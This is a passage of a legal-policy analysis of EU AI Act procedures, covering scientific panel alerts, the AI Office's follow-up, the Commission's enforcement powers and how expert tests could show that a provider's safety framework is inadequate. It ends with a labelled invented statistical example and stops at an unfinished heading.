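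The silence procedure could decide whether an alert is issued. In its usual form, someone circulates a text with a deadline, and the text passes unless a member objects. A member who never opened the email would then count towards the majority, whereas in an ordinary vote the same member would in effect count against. Article 8 leaves room for the procedure in general, but using it for alerts fits badly with Article 18, which requires a decision by a majority of the members, because it is not obvious that 31 people who didn't reply have decided anything. A company's lawyers would surely attack an alert that rested on unanswered emails. The procedure is better kept for routine matters such as approving minutes.

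The experts also need time to read documents before a meeting. The European Commission's rules for the AI Board require the AI Office to send documents at least seven calendar days before a meeting, or three in urgent cases if the Chair agrees in advance. The panel could adopt a similar rule, because Article 18 allows it to add "more specific procedures" for alerts, but the Secretariat proposes these procedures and must agree to them.

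### Voting on documents that most members cannot read

Suppose that the Commission has appointed a rapporteur and two contributors, and that only these three have obtained and read the company's test results. Even if all three vote for the alert, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed must come from members who have not read the results. The members who authorised the request will not have read them either, unless they belong to the team.

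It is unclear how much the team may tell the rest of the panel. The Regulation forbids experts to disclose confidential information from their work and gives only the team access to it, but doesn't mention summaries. The team may surely say, "We have read the results and they worry us." It would be more persuasive to say, "The company's own testers got past the filter in 40 of 100 attempts", but that would disclose a confidential result to 57 people without access.

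The alert itself raises the same difficulty, because it must describe "the relevant facts". If the draft repeats the company's results, every member who reads it before voting sees them, but if it omits them, members vote on a text without its best evidence. The draft could instead cite the documents by title and page. The AI Office already has them and can look up the passages, while the voters see the reasoning and the public evidence. The rapporteur might also ask the AI Office to agree on a summary that the whole panel may read. The Regulation neither provides for this nor rules it out.

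The problem is less serious than it looks, because large committees often rely on a few members who have studied a file, and the panel only has to decide whether there is reason to suspect a risk. Colleagues can ask whether all three team members agree. The AI Office has the same papers, so it would quickly notice if a rapporteur exaggerated.

But this kind of trust works best when the team is unanimous and the subject is familiar. If one contributor thinks the results are harmless, the other 57 have no way to check who is right. A careful member might abstain, and an abstention counts against the alert. An alert based on a document that would convince any expert who read it may therefore get fewer votes than one based on a cruder test that everyone can repeat. The three colleagues would do well to build their case on the public tests and use the company's documents to confirm it.

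Allowing more people to read the files would help. The Future of Life Institute's wording allowed "one or more contributors", which could have meant a larger team, but the final text fixes the number at two. The Commission restricted access to protect trade secrets and confidential information, and a leak could do real harm if the documents explained how to defeat a safeguard. A team of six would give the voters more colleagues to question than a team of three, though it is hard to say whether it would leak more.

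### Sending, correcting and withdrawing an alert

Once 31 members have agreed, the panel sends the alert and its supporting evidence through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. Security matters because an alert can contain trade secrets and may describe a weakness that attackers could use. The interface must also allow the panel to withdraw, correct or modify an alert it has sent.

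The panel might want to change or withdraw an alert if the three colleagues discover a fault in their tests, or if the provider repairs its filter within days. But Article 18 doesn't specify who may do this. Correcting the provider's telephone number hardly needs a vote, but rewriting the reasons or withdrawing the alert surely does, because otherwise a handful of members could undo what 31 had decided.

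If withdrawal also takes 31 votes, an alert could stand after losing its majority support. For example, if two of the original 31 supporters changed their minds and the 29 members who never supported it didn't vote, the alert would stand with 29 supporters and two opponents. That may be acceptable, because the AI Office can close an alert itself if it decides not to act.

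## What happens after an alert reaches the AI Office?

The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert or close it. Article 19 of the European Commission's rules on the panel (Implementing Regulation 2025/454) defines acting as launching a measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. Those articles cover demands for information, evaluations of the model and requests that the provider make changes. A provider can be fined only later, and only if it broke a rule or refused to cooperate.

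### Two weeks to act or close

The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and if the AI Office asks a question, the alert is incomplete until the answer arrives. Under Article 19, the Office sends such questions to "the requesting member of the scientific panel", but an alert comes from the whole panel and has no requesting member. The drafters probably copied the wording from the rule on document requests, where a single rapporteur makes the request. Whoever drafted the alert would presumably answer, though it is unclear whether an answer with important new facts would need another vote.

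In fourteen days, the AI Office can read an alert, repeat a few of its tests and call the provider, but it has far too little time to establish whether a model is dangerous. It is therefore deciding whether the matter deserves investigation. The panel rules attach no consequence to a missed deadline, so the alert doesn't lapse and the AI Office isn't obliged to act on it.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model, but only has to inform the Board before taking other measures. This makes a request for information the easiest measure to launch within two weeks, and probably the most likely result of a first alert.

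Once the AI Office decides to act, the Secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors, in consultation with the panel's Chair, to advise the Commission on the measures. For the panel's other tasks, the Commission "may" make such appointments, so the panel's role is more secure in the follow-up than in its other work. But the three advisers need not have written the alert or voted for it. The rules don't require the Commission to follow their advice or guarantee the advisers access to what the provider submits.

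### Closing an alert without giving reasons

If the AI Office decides not to take any measure, it "shall close" the alert. Article 19 doesn't require it to explain that decision, even though at least 31 experts backed the alert. The same Regulation does require the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request to obtain a provider's documents for a rapporteur (Article 16), and when it turns down a national authority that wants the panel's help (Article 14).

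A rapporteur needs the reasons for a refused document request to write a better one, and the panel also needs to know why the AI Office closed an alert. The Office may have found the evidence weak, thought the harm too small for Union level, or already been dealing with the problem privately, and each reason would call for a different response. It is therefore not very convincing to defend the difference in treatment on the ground that a refused request stops a rapporteur's work, while an alert is closed after the panel has finished its own.

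The Member States may not learn that an alert has been closed either. The AI Office must tell the Board about measures it takes and report regularly on the panel's document requests, but it has no similar duty for alerts it closes.

Some of this secrecy may be avoidable. Article 12 of the panel rules requires the Secretariat to publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except where this would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests. Article 12 doesn't mention alerts, but an alert could count as an opinion. Even then, the Secretariat could withhold much of an alert that described how to defeat a safeguard. General EU law on expert opinions may also require some explanation where Article 19 does not.

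Closing an alert doesn't mean the AI Office has found the model safe. The Office can return to the subject on its own initiative, and the panel can send another alert if it gets better evidence and another 31 votes.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission's powers become progressively more severe, but it does not have to use all of them or always follow the same order. The tests for using them also vary considerably.

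| Step | Provision of the Act | Test | If the provider doesn't comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured dialogue | 91(2), 92(7), 93(2) | None | No fine for declining to talk |
| Request for information | 91(1) | Documentation under Articles 53 and 55, or other information necessary to assess compliance | Fine |
| Evaluation of compliance | 92(1)(a) | Information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient | Fine for denying access |
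| Evaluation of risk | 92(1)(b) | The model is classified as systemic, and the aim is to investigate systemic risks at Union level | Fine for denying access |
| Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | 93(1)(a) | Necessary and appropriate | Fine |
| Mitigation measures | 93(1)(b) | Necessary and appropriate, after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level | Fine |
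| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93(1)(c) | Necessary and appropriate | Fine |
| Binding commitments | 93(3) | The provider of a systemic model offers them during a structured dialogue | The Commission can reopen proceedings it has closed |
| Fine | 101 | Intentional or negligent infringement or failure to cooperate | – |
| Designation as a systemic-risk model | 52(4) | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, judged by Annex XIII | – |

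The AI Office may open a **structured dialogue** with the provider before it demands information, requests access to a model or asks for measures. Before an evaluation, the dialogue can cover the provider's internal tests, safeguards and other procedures for reducing risk. This is a natural first response to an alert. Since 2025, the AI Office has held less formal "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough.

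It is doubtful whether a dialogue alone is enough to keep an alert open. Articles 91 to 93 describe dialogue as coming before a measure, so on a strict reading, an AI Office that wanted only a dialogue would have to close the alert first. The Office seems more likely to treat the dialogue as the start of a measure.

**Request for information.** The Commission can demand the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, which should include its safety framework, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The provider must answer, and the Commission can fine it for failing to reply or for giving an incomplete or misleading reply. In autumn 2026, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests to which the panel had contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

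The Article 91(1) test fits some alerts better than others, because it concerns compliance, while an alert reports a risk. For a model with systemic risk, the difference hardly matters, because Article 55 obliges the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a record of how often its filters fail bears directly on that duty. Article 55 doesn't apply to other models. The Commission could still ask for the Article 53 documentation of how the provider tested such a model, but it would have more trouble justifying a demand for, say, records of customers' attempts at misuse. In that case, a request initiated by the panel under Article 91(3) may work better, since it depends on what the panel needs for its tasks.

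### Evaluating the model

An alert makes the clearest legal difference at the evaluation stage. The AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. An evaluation to investigate systemic risks has no such precondition, and the European Commission's text of Article 92 provides for one "in particular" after a qualified alert on the concrete-risk ground. The AI Office could therefore go from an alert to an evaluation without first sending the provider a list of questions. The phrase "in particular" means it could also do this without an alert, but it would then have to find its own reasons for choosing that model.

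This ground covers only models already classified as having systemic risk. If the alert concerns an unclassified model, the Commission would have to designate it first or evaluate compliance instead.

The Act left the details of evaluations to an implementing act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) supplies them, along with the procedure for fines. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission therefore had no detailed procedure for using some of its enforcement powers during the first eight days it held them.

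When the Commission requests access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline, and may set minimum standards for the speed and capacity of the connection. Evaluators can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure it runs on, and for a way to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also order the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider doesn't learn which tests they run.

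All this would help settle disputes that an alert may start. The provider might say that the three colleagues were lucky in their break-in tests, or that a recent update has fixed the problem. Evaluators with full access could run thousands of attempts on the current version, with the filters on and off, and work out how much of the protection comes from the filters and how much from the model itself.

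The Commission normally selects outside evaluators through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, but it can appoint panel members directly, and these could include people who worked on the alert. They would know the problem well, though a provider might complain that they had already made up their minds. The provider may submit observations on whether an expert meets the Act's criteria, but the Commission can end an appointment based on these only if they "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't.

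The AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to begin an evaluation. Neither the Act nor the implementing act sets a deadline for finishing one, so the panel may wait months for the result.

### Why the missing Article 55 matters

If an evaluation confirms the panel's concerns, the Commission can request action from the provider under Article 93. Although this is formally a request, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined.

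The first kind of request is for measures to comply with "Articles 53 and 54". Article 53 contains the basic duties on documentation and copyright, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, doesn't mention Article 55. euaiact.com's *Article 93* describes the text as unchanged since adoption, so the omission isn't new.

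However, *Article 55* (compliance-ai-h.pages.dev) contains the duties behind a safety framework, including testing the model with state-of-the-art methods. So the Commission can demand to see a safety framework under Article 91, but it cannot use Article 93(1)(a) to ask the provider to correct it.

The omission of Article 55 from Article 93(1)(a) may have been a mistake. Recital 164 says that compliance with the duties of model providers in general should be "enforceable, inter alia, through requests", and makes no exception for Article 55. But the omission also makes some sense as a choice. Judging whether a company does enough about the risk of cyberattacks is a harder technical question than checking whether a summary of training data is missing. Legislators may have wanted the model tested before the Commission told a company how to make it safer, as Article 93(1)(b) requires for mitigation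 measures. This doesn't explain why the Commission can't use either point to request compliance with Article 55 duties that have little to do with mitigation, such as reporting serious incidents.

The Commission would ordinarily evaluate a model before requesting stronger safeguards. An alert from the panel can prompt the evaluation, and if the evaluation gives rise to a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can request mitigation. If a provider had released a model without the outside tests it promised in its framework, the Commission could use this route to request better filters, and arguably the missing tests as well. Requesting clearer wording in the framework would be much harder, since clearer wording doesn't reduce a risk by itself.

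The Commission can work around this gap. It can fine a provider for infringing Article 55 without first requesting measures, and a provider that wants to avoid a second fine will have to change its practices. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Oddly, Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation first, although taking a model off the market is far more drastic than improving a filter. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU measures must be proportionate.

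Commitments may be the most practical option. During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer mitigation measures. The Commission may then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. No evaluation has to come first, so a provider could promise new safeguards, or a better procedure for testing them, within weeks of an alert. Both sides have reasons to like this, because the company avoids a long investigation and the Commission gets a result without having to prove anything. However, they might settle for too little. The panel's three advisers could warn against a weak offer, but the panel cannot veto it.

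It is also unclear what penalty a provider would face for breaking a commitment. Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, but providers offer commitments rather than being asked for them. At a minimum, the implementing act allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments.

### Fines and urgent orders

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the cap on fines is 3% of a company's turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million.

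To fine a provider, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The conduct can be an infringement of the Act, a failure to answer a request for information properly, a failure to carry out a requested measure, or a refusal to give evaluators access. The risk a model poses is not itself grounds for a fine. If the panel reports a serious risk from a model whose provider has complied with the Act, the Commission may request mitigation, but it can fine the provider only if the provider then refuses or obstructs the investigation.

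Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. Under the implementing act, the provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages excluding annexes. When setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

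The provider may never see the alert that started the case. Its right of access to the Commission's file excludes confidential information, correspondence and internal documents of the scientific panel, among other bodies, and an alert could well fall under that exclusion. However, the Commission must hand over every document mentioned in its preliminary findings, with confidential passages blacked out if necessary. It must therefore either cite the alert, which exposes the panel's reasoning to the provider's lawyers, or use it only as a lead to evidence from its own investigation. The second option seems safer, particularly if the evaluators have since repeated the tests behind the alert under better conditions.

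The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the date of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. The five years start again whenever the Commission requests information, asks for access to a model, opens proceedings or invites the provider to a structured dialogue, so a slow investigation need not run out of time. The total limit is ten years, excluding time spent in court.

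The implementing act adds an emergency power that Articles 90 to 93 don't contain. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks right at first sight, and an infringement of Article 55 qualifies. This would be the fastest strong response to an alert about an imminent danger, provided that the alert or the AI Office's own checks also pointed to a broken rule.

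A provider that received such an order would probably challenge its legal basis. Article 101(6) required the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and a power to block a product before those proceedings begin seems to go beyond procedural detail. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request the withdrawal of a model, so the order only speeds up something the Act allows. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

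### Designating a model as systemic

The table lists designation last because it is not one of the powers in Articles 91 to 93, but an unclassified model may have to be designated before the other steps are taken. Designation makes the provider subject to Article 55 and allows for an evaluation of systemic risks and for binding commitments.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, a provider that disagrees with the decision must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A provider that reports its own model can object earlier, by arguing in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite its high-impact capabilities.

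Under Article 19 of the panel rules, the AI Office must close an alert if it launches no measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, and designation is not such a measure. If the panel alerts the AI Office to an unreported model and the Commission promptly designates it but does nothing else, the AI Office must still close the alert, even though the panel got everything it asked for. A count of closed alerts would therefore overstate how often the Commission ignored its experts unless it excluded such cases.

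### Other ways for a concern to reach the AI Office

Under recital 162, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, the AI Office should be able to investigate possible infringements without an alert from the panel, either on its own initiative after its own monitoring or at the request of a national market surveillance authority. Companies and their staff can also give it information.

| Source | Who can send it | Subject | What the AI Office must do |
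| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified alert | A majority of the panel's members | A concrete risk at Union level, or a model that belongs in the systemic class | Decide within two weeks whether to act or close the alert |
| Downstream complaint | A company whose AI system is built on another company's model | An infringement by the model's provider | Hear the complainant before closing any fining proceedings that the complaint started |
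| Whistleblower report | Eligible professionals, such as a provider's staff | A suspected breach | Keep the report confidential |
| Serious-incident report | The provider of a systemic model | A serious incident | No response specified in Article 55 |

Downstream complaints are the closest to alerts in form. Both must give reasons, describe the facts and name the provider's point of contact. Under Article 89 (ai-act-law.eu), a complaint must also identify the provisions concerned and explain why the provider has infringed them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) extends to Article 55, so a customer can complain directly about a provider's failure to mitigate systemic risk, while the panel has to start from the risk. But customers may hesitate to accuse a supplier whose model their own product depends on.

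A complainant also has the right to express its views before the Commission drops fining proceedings that resulted from its complaint. The panel has no comparable right when it issues an alert. However, Article 89 sets no deadline for deciding what to do with a complaint, so the panel can expect a quicker first decision than a complainant can.

Whistleblowers can supply the evidence the panel finds hardest to get, such as proof that managers saw a bad test result and released the model anyway. A single engineer can report this without the support of 30 colleagues. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* says the anonymous reporting tool is for "eligible professionals", and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions confidentiality for all submissions. But the value of an anonymous report depends on the documents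 that come with it, and the AI Office may have trouble asking follow-up questions. Such a report and a panel alert would strengthen each other, because the report could show what the company knew and the alert could show what the model can do.

A serious-incident report is the only one of the four that the law requires, and Article 55 obliges the provider to send it "without undue delay". The provider has the best access to the facts but also the strongest motive to make them look harmless. Its report is usually about harm that has already happened, whereas the panel can warn of harm that has not. If the provider leaves out an incident that the panel later describes in an alert, the omission may itself be an infringement, which would give the Commission a ground for a fine that the risk alone did not.

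An outside researcher who discovers that a model is dangerous fits none of these categories. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to individuals, but it covers AI systems and excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. The downstream channel is for companies that build on the model, and the whistleblower tool is for insiders. The researcher can still write to the AI Office, which may ignore the letter. The researcher can also send the results to a member of the panel, who would have to persuade 30 other members to support an alert.

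## How could expert findings show that a safety framework falls short?

Before test results about a model can show that its provider has a poor safety framework, someone has to compare the results with what the provider wrote in the framework, and the framework with what the law requires. Most of the leading companies have signed the Code of Practice, so the obvious standard for them is its chapter on safety and security.

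### What the Code requires of a framework

The European Commission describes its *Safety & Security Chapter* as relevant only to the "small number of providers" with the most advanced models. In a statement at the head of the chapter, the experts who led the drafting assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. Each signatory must have a "state-of-the-art" framework in place at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. It must also write a Model Report giving the model's test results and the company's reasons for releasing it.

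A framework is built around risk tiers, which are levels of capability that the company decides in advance represent a certain amount of risk, such as "the model can take over a small firm's network without human help". Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model hasn't yet reached. Companies must set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

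Reaching a tier doesn't automatically make a risk unacceptable. The framework must explain how the company uses its tiers to decide which risks are acceptable, and why that method is sound. The decision must include a safety margin, because tests may understate what a model can do and users may find ways around its safeguards. A company that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it before going any further with the model, and may have to keep the model off the market or recall it.

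For each tier, the framework must describe the safeguards the company would need, though only at a "high level". It must also forecast when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company must give its assumptions. The framework must cover who in the company is responsible for which risks, when lighter tests take place during development, and whether governments or other outsiders have a say in releases.

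The company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework no longer works or that staff aren't following it. The assessment covers adequacy, meaning whether the framework suits the company's models now and over the next 12 months, and adherence, meaning whether the company has followed it. The company must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework and every update within five business days of approving it.

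Companies choose how much risk to accept, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must set that level in advance and cannot flexibly adjust it just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this "pre-commitment". A company can still rewrite its framework, which weakens the commitment, but it must record how and why in a changelog. The AI Office's experts could then at least see whether the company raised a tier just before a model was due to cross it.

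### Providers that have not signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to frameworks. Meta has not signed any part of the Code.

A company like Meta still has to comply with Article 55 of the Act, but it can do so without following the Code. In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) expects non-signatories to explain how their measures ensure compliance, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing those measures with the Code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

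The same expert finding therefore counts differently for signatories and non-signatories. A signatory whose framework has no measurable tier for cyberattacks departs from the Code, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A non-signatory without such a tier may try to control the risk in another way, for example by having outside testers examine every new version and letting them veto its release. Experts would then have to judge whether this controls the risk as well as a tier would, which is harder than finding a gap in a document.

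Even a signatory that departs from the Code does not, by that fact alone, infringe the Act, but it loses its easiest way of showing compliance and has to find another.

### Three faults and the evidence for each

A framework can fall short because its content is inadequate, because the company doesn't follow it, or because the model has developed beyond what it was written to cover. Test results alone rarely show which of these is the reason.

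| Fault | Expert finding that would point to it | Company documents needed as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate content | Competent testers cannot tell whether a model has reached a tier, or the prescribed tests miss abilities that better methods reveal | The unredacted framework and the company's reasons for its tiers and methods |
| Framework not followed | The company's tests were weaker or later than the framework required | Dated test records, the release decision and the latest framework assessment |
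| Framework overtaken by the model | The model has abilities that the framework didn't provide for, or its safeguards fail against new attacks | Version history, monitoring results and records of when the company learned of the change |

#### Inadequate content

Experts can find some gaps just by reading a provider's framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the published frameworks of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the Code's measures on release decisions and responsibility for risk. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, offers a template framework based mainly on the Code. The template would be a useful checklist, although METR warns that it may not fully meet the Code's requirements.

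Companies only have to publish summaries, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A forecast that is missing from the summary may be in the full version. An apparent gap is therefore often only a reason to ask the AI Office to check its unredacted copy.

Experts can test whether a risk tier is too vague by giving two experienced teams the same results and asking each whether the model has reached it. If the tier is "significant help to attackers" and the teams disagree, the tier is hardly measurable. Experts can also check the company's methods. For example, a framework might measure hacking ability only with multiple-choice questions. If a model that does badly on these breaks into practice networks once it has the right tools, the prescribed test is not state of the art, regardless of what the company concluded from it.

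A company has two good defences against such criticism. The first is that the framework needs only a high-level description of safeguards, so experts cannot fault it for not explaining how a filter works. Those details belong in the Model Report. The second is that the company decides how much risk it accepts, so experts cannot reject a risk tier just because they would have set it lower.

This second defence has limits, because the company must justify its tiers and the Code's preamble requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A company that accepted any cyberattack short of a national blackout would have defined a tier, but not one that served that aim. Experts will usually do better to challenge the justification than the number. They might find, for instance, that the company assumed attackers would give up after one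 failed attempt.

#### A framework not followed

Outsiders can rarely tell that a company skipped a promised test, though external evaluators may notice signs of haste. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so evaluators who got three days have reason to complain. Even having no external testing doesn't prove a breach, because the Code allows it if the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any.

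Proof has to come from the company's records. The company must describe in its Model Report how it decided to release the model, and it must be able to show the AI Office its key decisions on request. The framework assessment may be the most useful document, because the company must use it to list and explain every departure from the framework since the last assessment. But the Code doesn't require companies to send this assessment to the AI Office, so the Commission would have to ask for it.

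Engineers and lawyers can check dates and signatures, but the panel's scientists can help detect when a company followed its framework in form only. Suppose the framework requires thorough tests of a model's hacking ability, and the company has a dated report of one. An expert who reads the logs may see that the test software crashed in a third of the runs and that the company counted each crash as a failure by the model, so the low score partly reflects a faulty test.

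The AI Office might spot faults such as crashed runs without running its own test, because a Model Report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a third of the runs crashed, five samples would include at least one crash about 87% of the time. If a fault affected one run in 20, the chance of seeing it would be about 23%. The Office can ask for more samples, and an expert would know when to do so.

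#### A framework overtaken by the model

A company is at fault if it has reason to know that its framework is no longer adequate for a model and does not update it. The Code's examples of such reasons include a serious incident involving the company's own model or a similar one, safeguards that have become much less effective, and a material change in a model's abilities.

Expert findings can reveal the change and help establish when the company knew about it. If researchers send the company proof on 1 March that a new technique defeats its filters, the company can hardly claim in September to have just found out. It is less clear how quickly the company must act. The Code requires it to update the framework "without undue delay" after an assessment, and the Model Report within a "reasonable" time. The rule is stricter when the company deliberately changes the model, for example by giving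 it new tools. The company must then finish the new risk assessment and the updated Model Report before offering the changed version on the market.

The Model Report is a good source of evidence because the company must describe in it the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for release would no longer hold. If one of these conditions has occurred, the company can't easily argue that the change didn't matter. The company's forecasts are weaker evidence. A company that expected to reach the next tier in two years and got there in five months has forecast badly, but one miss is little evidence against a forecast that gave probabilities. The evidence would be stronger if every release surprised the company and it never changed its method.

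### How the panel can influence the judgment without an alert

The panel's tasks include helping to develop evaluation methods, and the choice of method can determine whether a model reaches a tier. The method sets whether testers give the model one try at each task or ten, whether they may retrain it to remove its refusals, and how much computing power they may use. These choices matter to every company, and if the panel helps the AI Office make them, it influences many later evaluations, including those that no alert has prompted.

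Under the Code, signatories must take into account relevant information from the scientific panel when they list the risks that their models might pose. They must also update a Model Report if better evaluation methods have materially undermined their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. The panel could therefore oblige several companies to revisit their assessments, without accusing any of them, by publishing a much better test for hacking ability. A company might object that it need only consider sources "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office". The wording is ambiguous, but that condition probably applies only to the other initiatives named in the same sentence, such as the international network of AI safety institutes.

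The AI Office would have practical reasons to adopt a method that the panel had developed. According to a Commission official quoted by Soares, the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in its AI safety team. A team of that size can't easily develop its own tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control while supervising the companies.

The panel can also give advice on its own initiative, which the Secretariat would normally have to publish. An alert needs 31 votes, but the European Commission left the voting rules for opinions to the panel's rules of procedure. The panel would not need confidential documents to give an opinion that single-try tests understate hacking ability, and that opinion would be relevant to every framework that relies on such tests. However, it could not show what any particular company had done.

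Panel members have the most direct influence when the European Commission appoints them to evaluate a model, because they then produce the evidence themselves. They can notice when a model fails because it lacks a tool rather than the ability, and give it the tool. Under the Commission's rules on proceedings, the provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

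Evaluators should expect the provider's experts to check their work. Once the Commission has sent a provider its preliminary findings in fining proceedings, the provider can engage outside technical experts, who may examine much of the Commission's file without redactions. Evaluators who kept only their final scores would have trouble responding to these experts.

### An invented example: 20% or 60%?

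The company, tests and results in this example are invented. Under the company's framework, a model reaches a tier for cyberattacks if it succeeds 50% of the time on a test of breaking into practice networks. The company has committed to selling models that reach this tier only to vetted customers. In its Model Report, the company gives a success rate of 20%, so it sells the model to everyone, with a filter meant to block requests for help with attacks.

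The Code generally requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. A group of outside experts gets this access and runs the test 40 times, with 24 successes. The panel issues an alert based partly on their results. The AI Office then orders an evaluation, and its evaluators run the test 200 times on the same version, with 120 successes.

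| Test | Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval | Chance of a result at least this high if the true rate were 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside experts | 24 of 40 | 60% | about 45% to 74% | about 13% |
| Official evaluation | 120 of 200 | 60% | about 53% to 67% | about 0.3% |

Both tests gave a rate of 60%, but a test is only a sample of what the model would do over thousands of runs. The interval is a range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the simplest textbook method, is:

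(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 24 successes in 40 runs, the interval is 59.1% plus or minus 14.5 percentage points. With 120 successes in 200 runs, it is 59.8% plus or minus 6.7 points, a little less than half as wide.

The outside experts cannot be confident that the model has passed the tier, because their interval includes 50%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would do this well or better in about one in every seven or eight such tests. But an alert needs only a reason to suspect, and there is more reason for suspicion than the interval alone suggests. If the company's 20% were the true rate under the experts' conditions, the chance of 24 or more successes in 40 would be less than one in ten million. It is almost certain that either the company's figure is wrong or the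 two tests measured different things, and the AI Office would want to know which.

The official evaluation supports the stronger claim that the model has passed the tier under the conditions of the test, because its whole interval lies above 50%. It also removes a doubt about the outside experts, who may have tried several tests and reported only the most alarming one. With ten separate tests of 40 runs each, a model with a true rate of 50% on all of them would score at least 60% on one or more about 76% of the time. The official evaluators chose their test before they saw any results, so they could not have picked it for its result.

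The safety margin could make the outside experts' test stronger evidence. Suppose the company had decided to treat a model as having reached the tier at 40%, to allow for weak tests. The lower end of the experts' interval is about 45%, so even 40 runs would be good evidence that the model had passed the 40% threshold and that the company should have acted.

Large numbers of runs can also mislead. Suppose the 200 official runs are ten runs on each of 20 networks. If the model almost always breaks into some networks and almost never into others, repeating runs on the same network adds little information. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same network, the 200 runs give only about as much evidence as 36 independent runs would about how the model would do on new networks. The interval widens to about 44% to 74%, which again includes 50%. This would matter less if the framework defined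 the tier by success on exactly those 20 networks, so the evaluators should check its wording before they decide how many networks to use.

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a statistical test for this. The Code requires evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", but its glossary mentions statistical significance and statistical power only as examples of how to show that results are sound. The Code sets no confidence level or minimum number of runs. The Commission could therefore act on a result whose interval included 50%, if other evidence supported the same conclusion, or decline to act on one whose interval lay entirely above 50%.

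A result of 60% also doesn't show what went wrong. If the company tested the model exactly as its framework prescribed and still got only 20%, the prescribed method is probably inadequate. If the framework required tests with full tools and the company left the tools out, it didn't follow the framework. If the company's result was accurate at release and a later update tripled the rate, the framework no longer fits the model, and the company should have reassessed the model before offering the update. The evaluators would need the test logs and the version history to choose between these explanations. Rerunning the company's original test on the original version would also help.

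### What the company could reply

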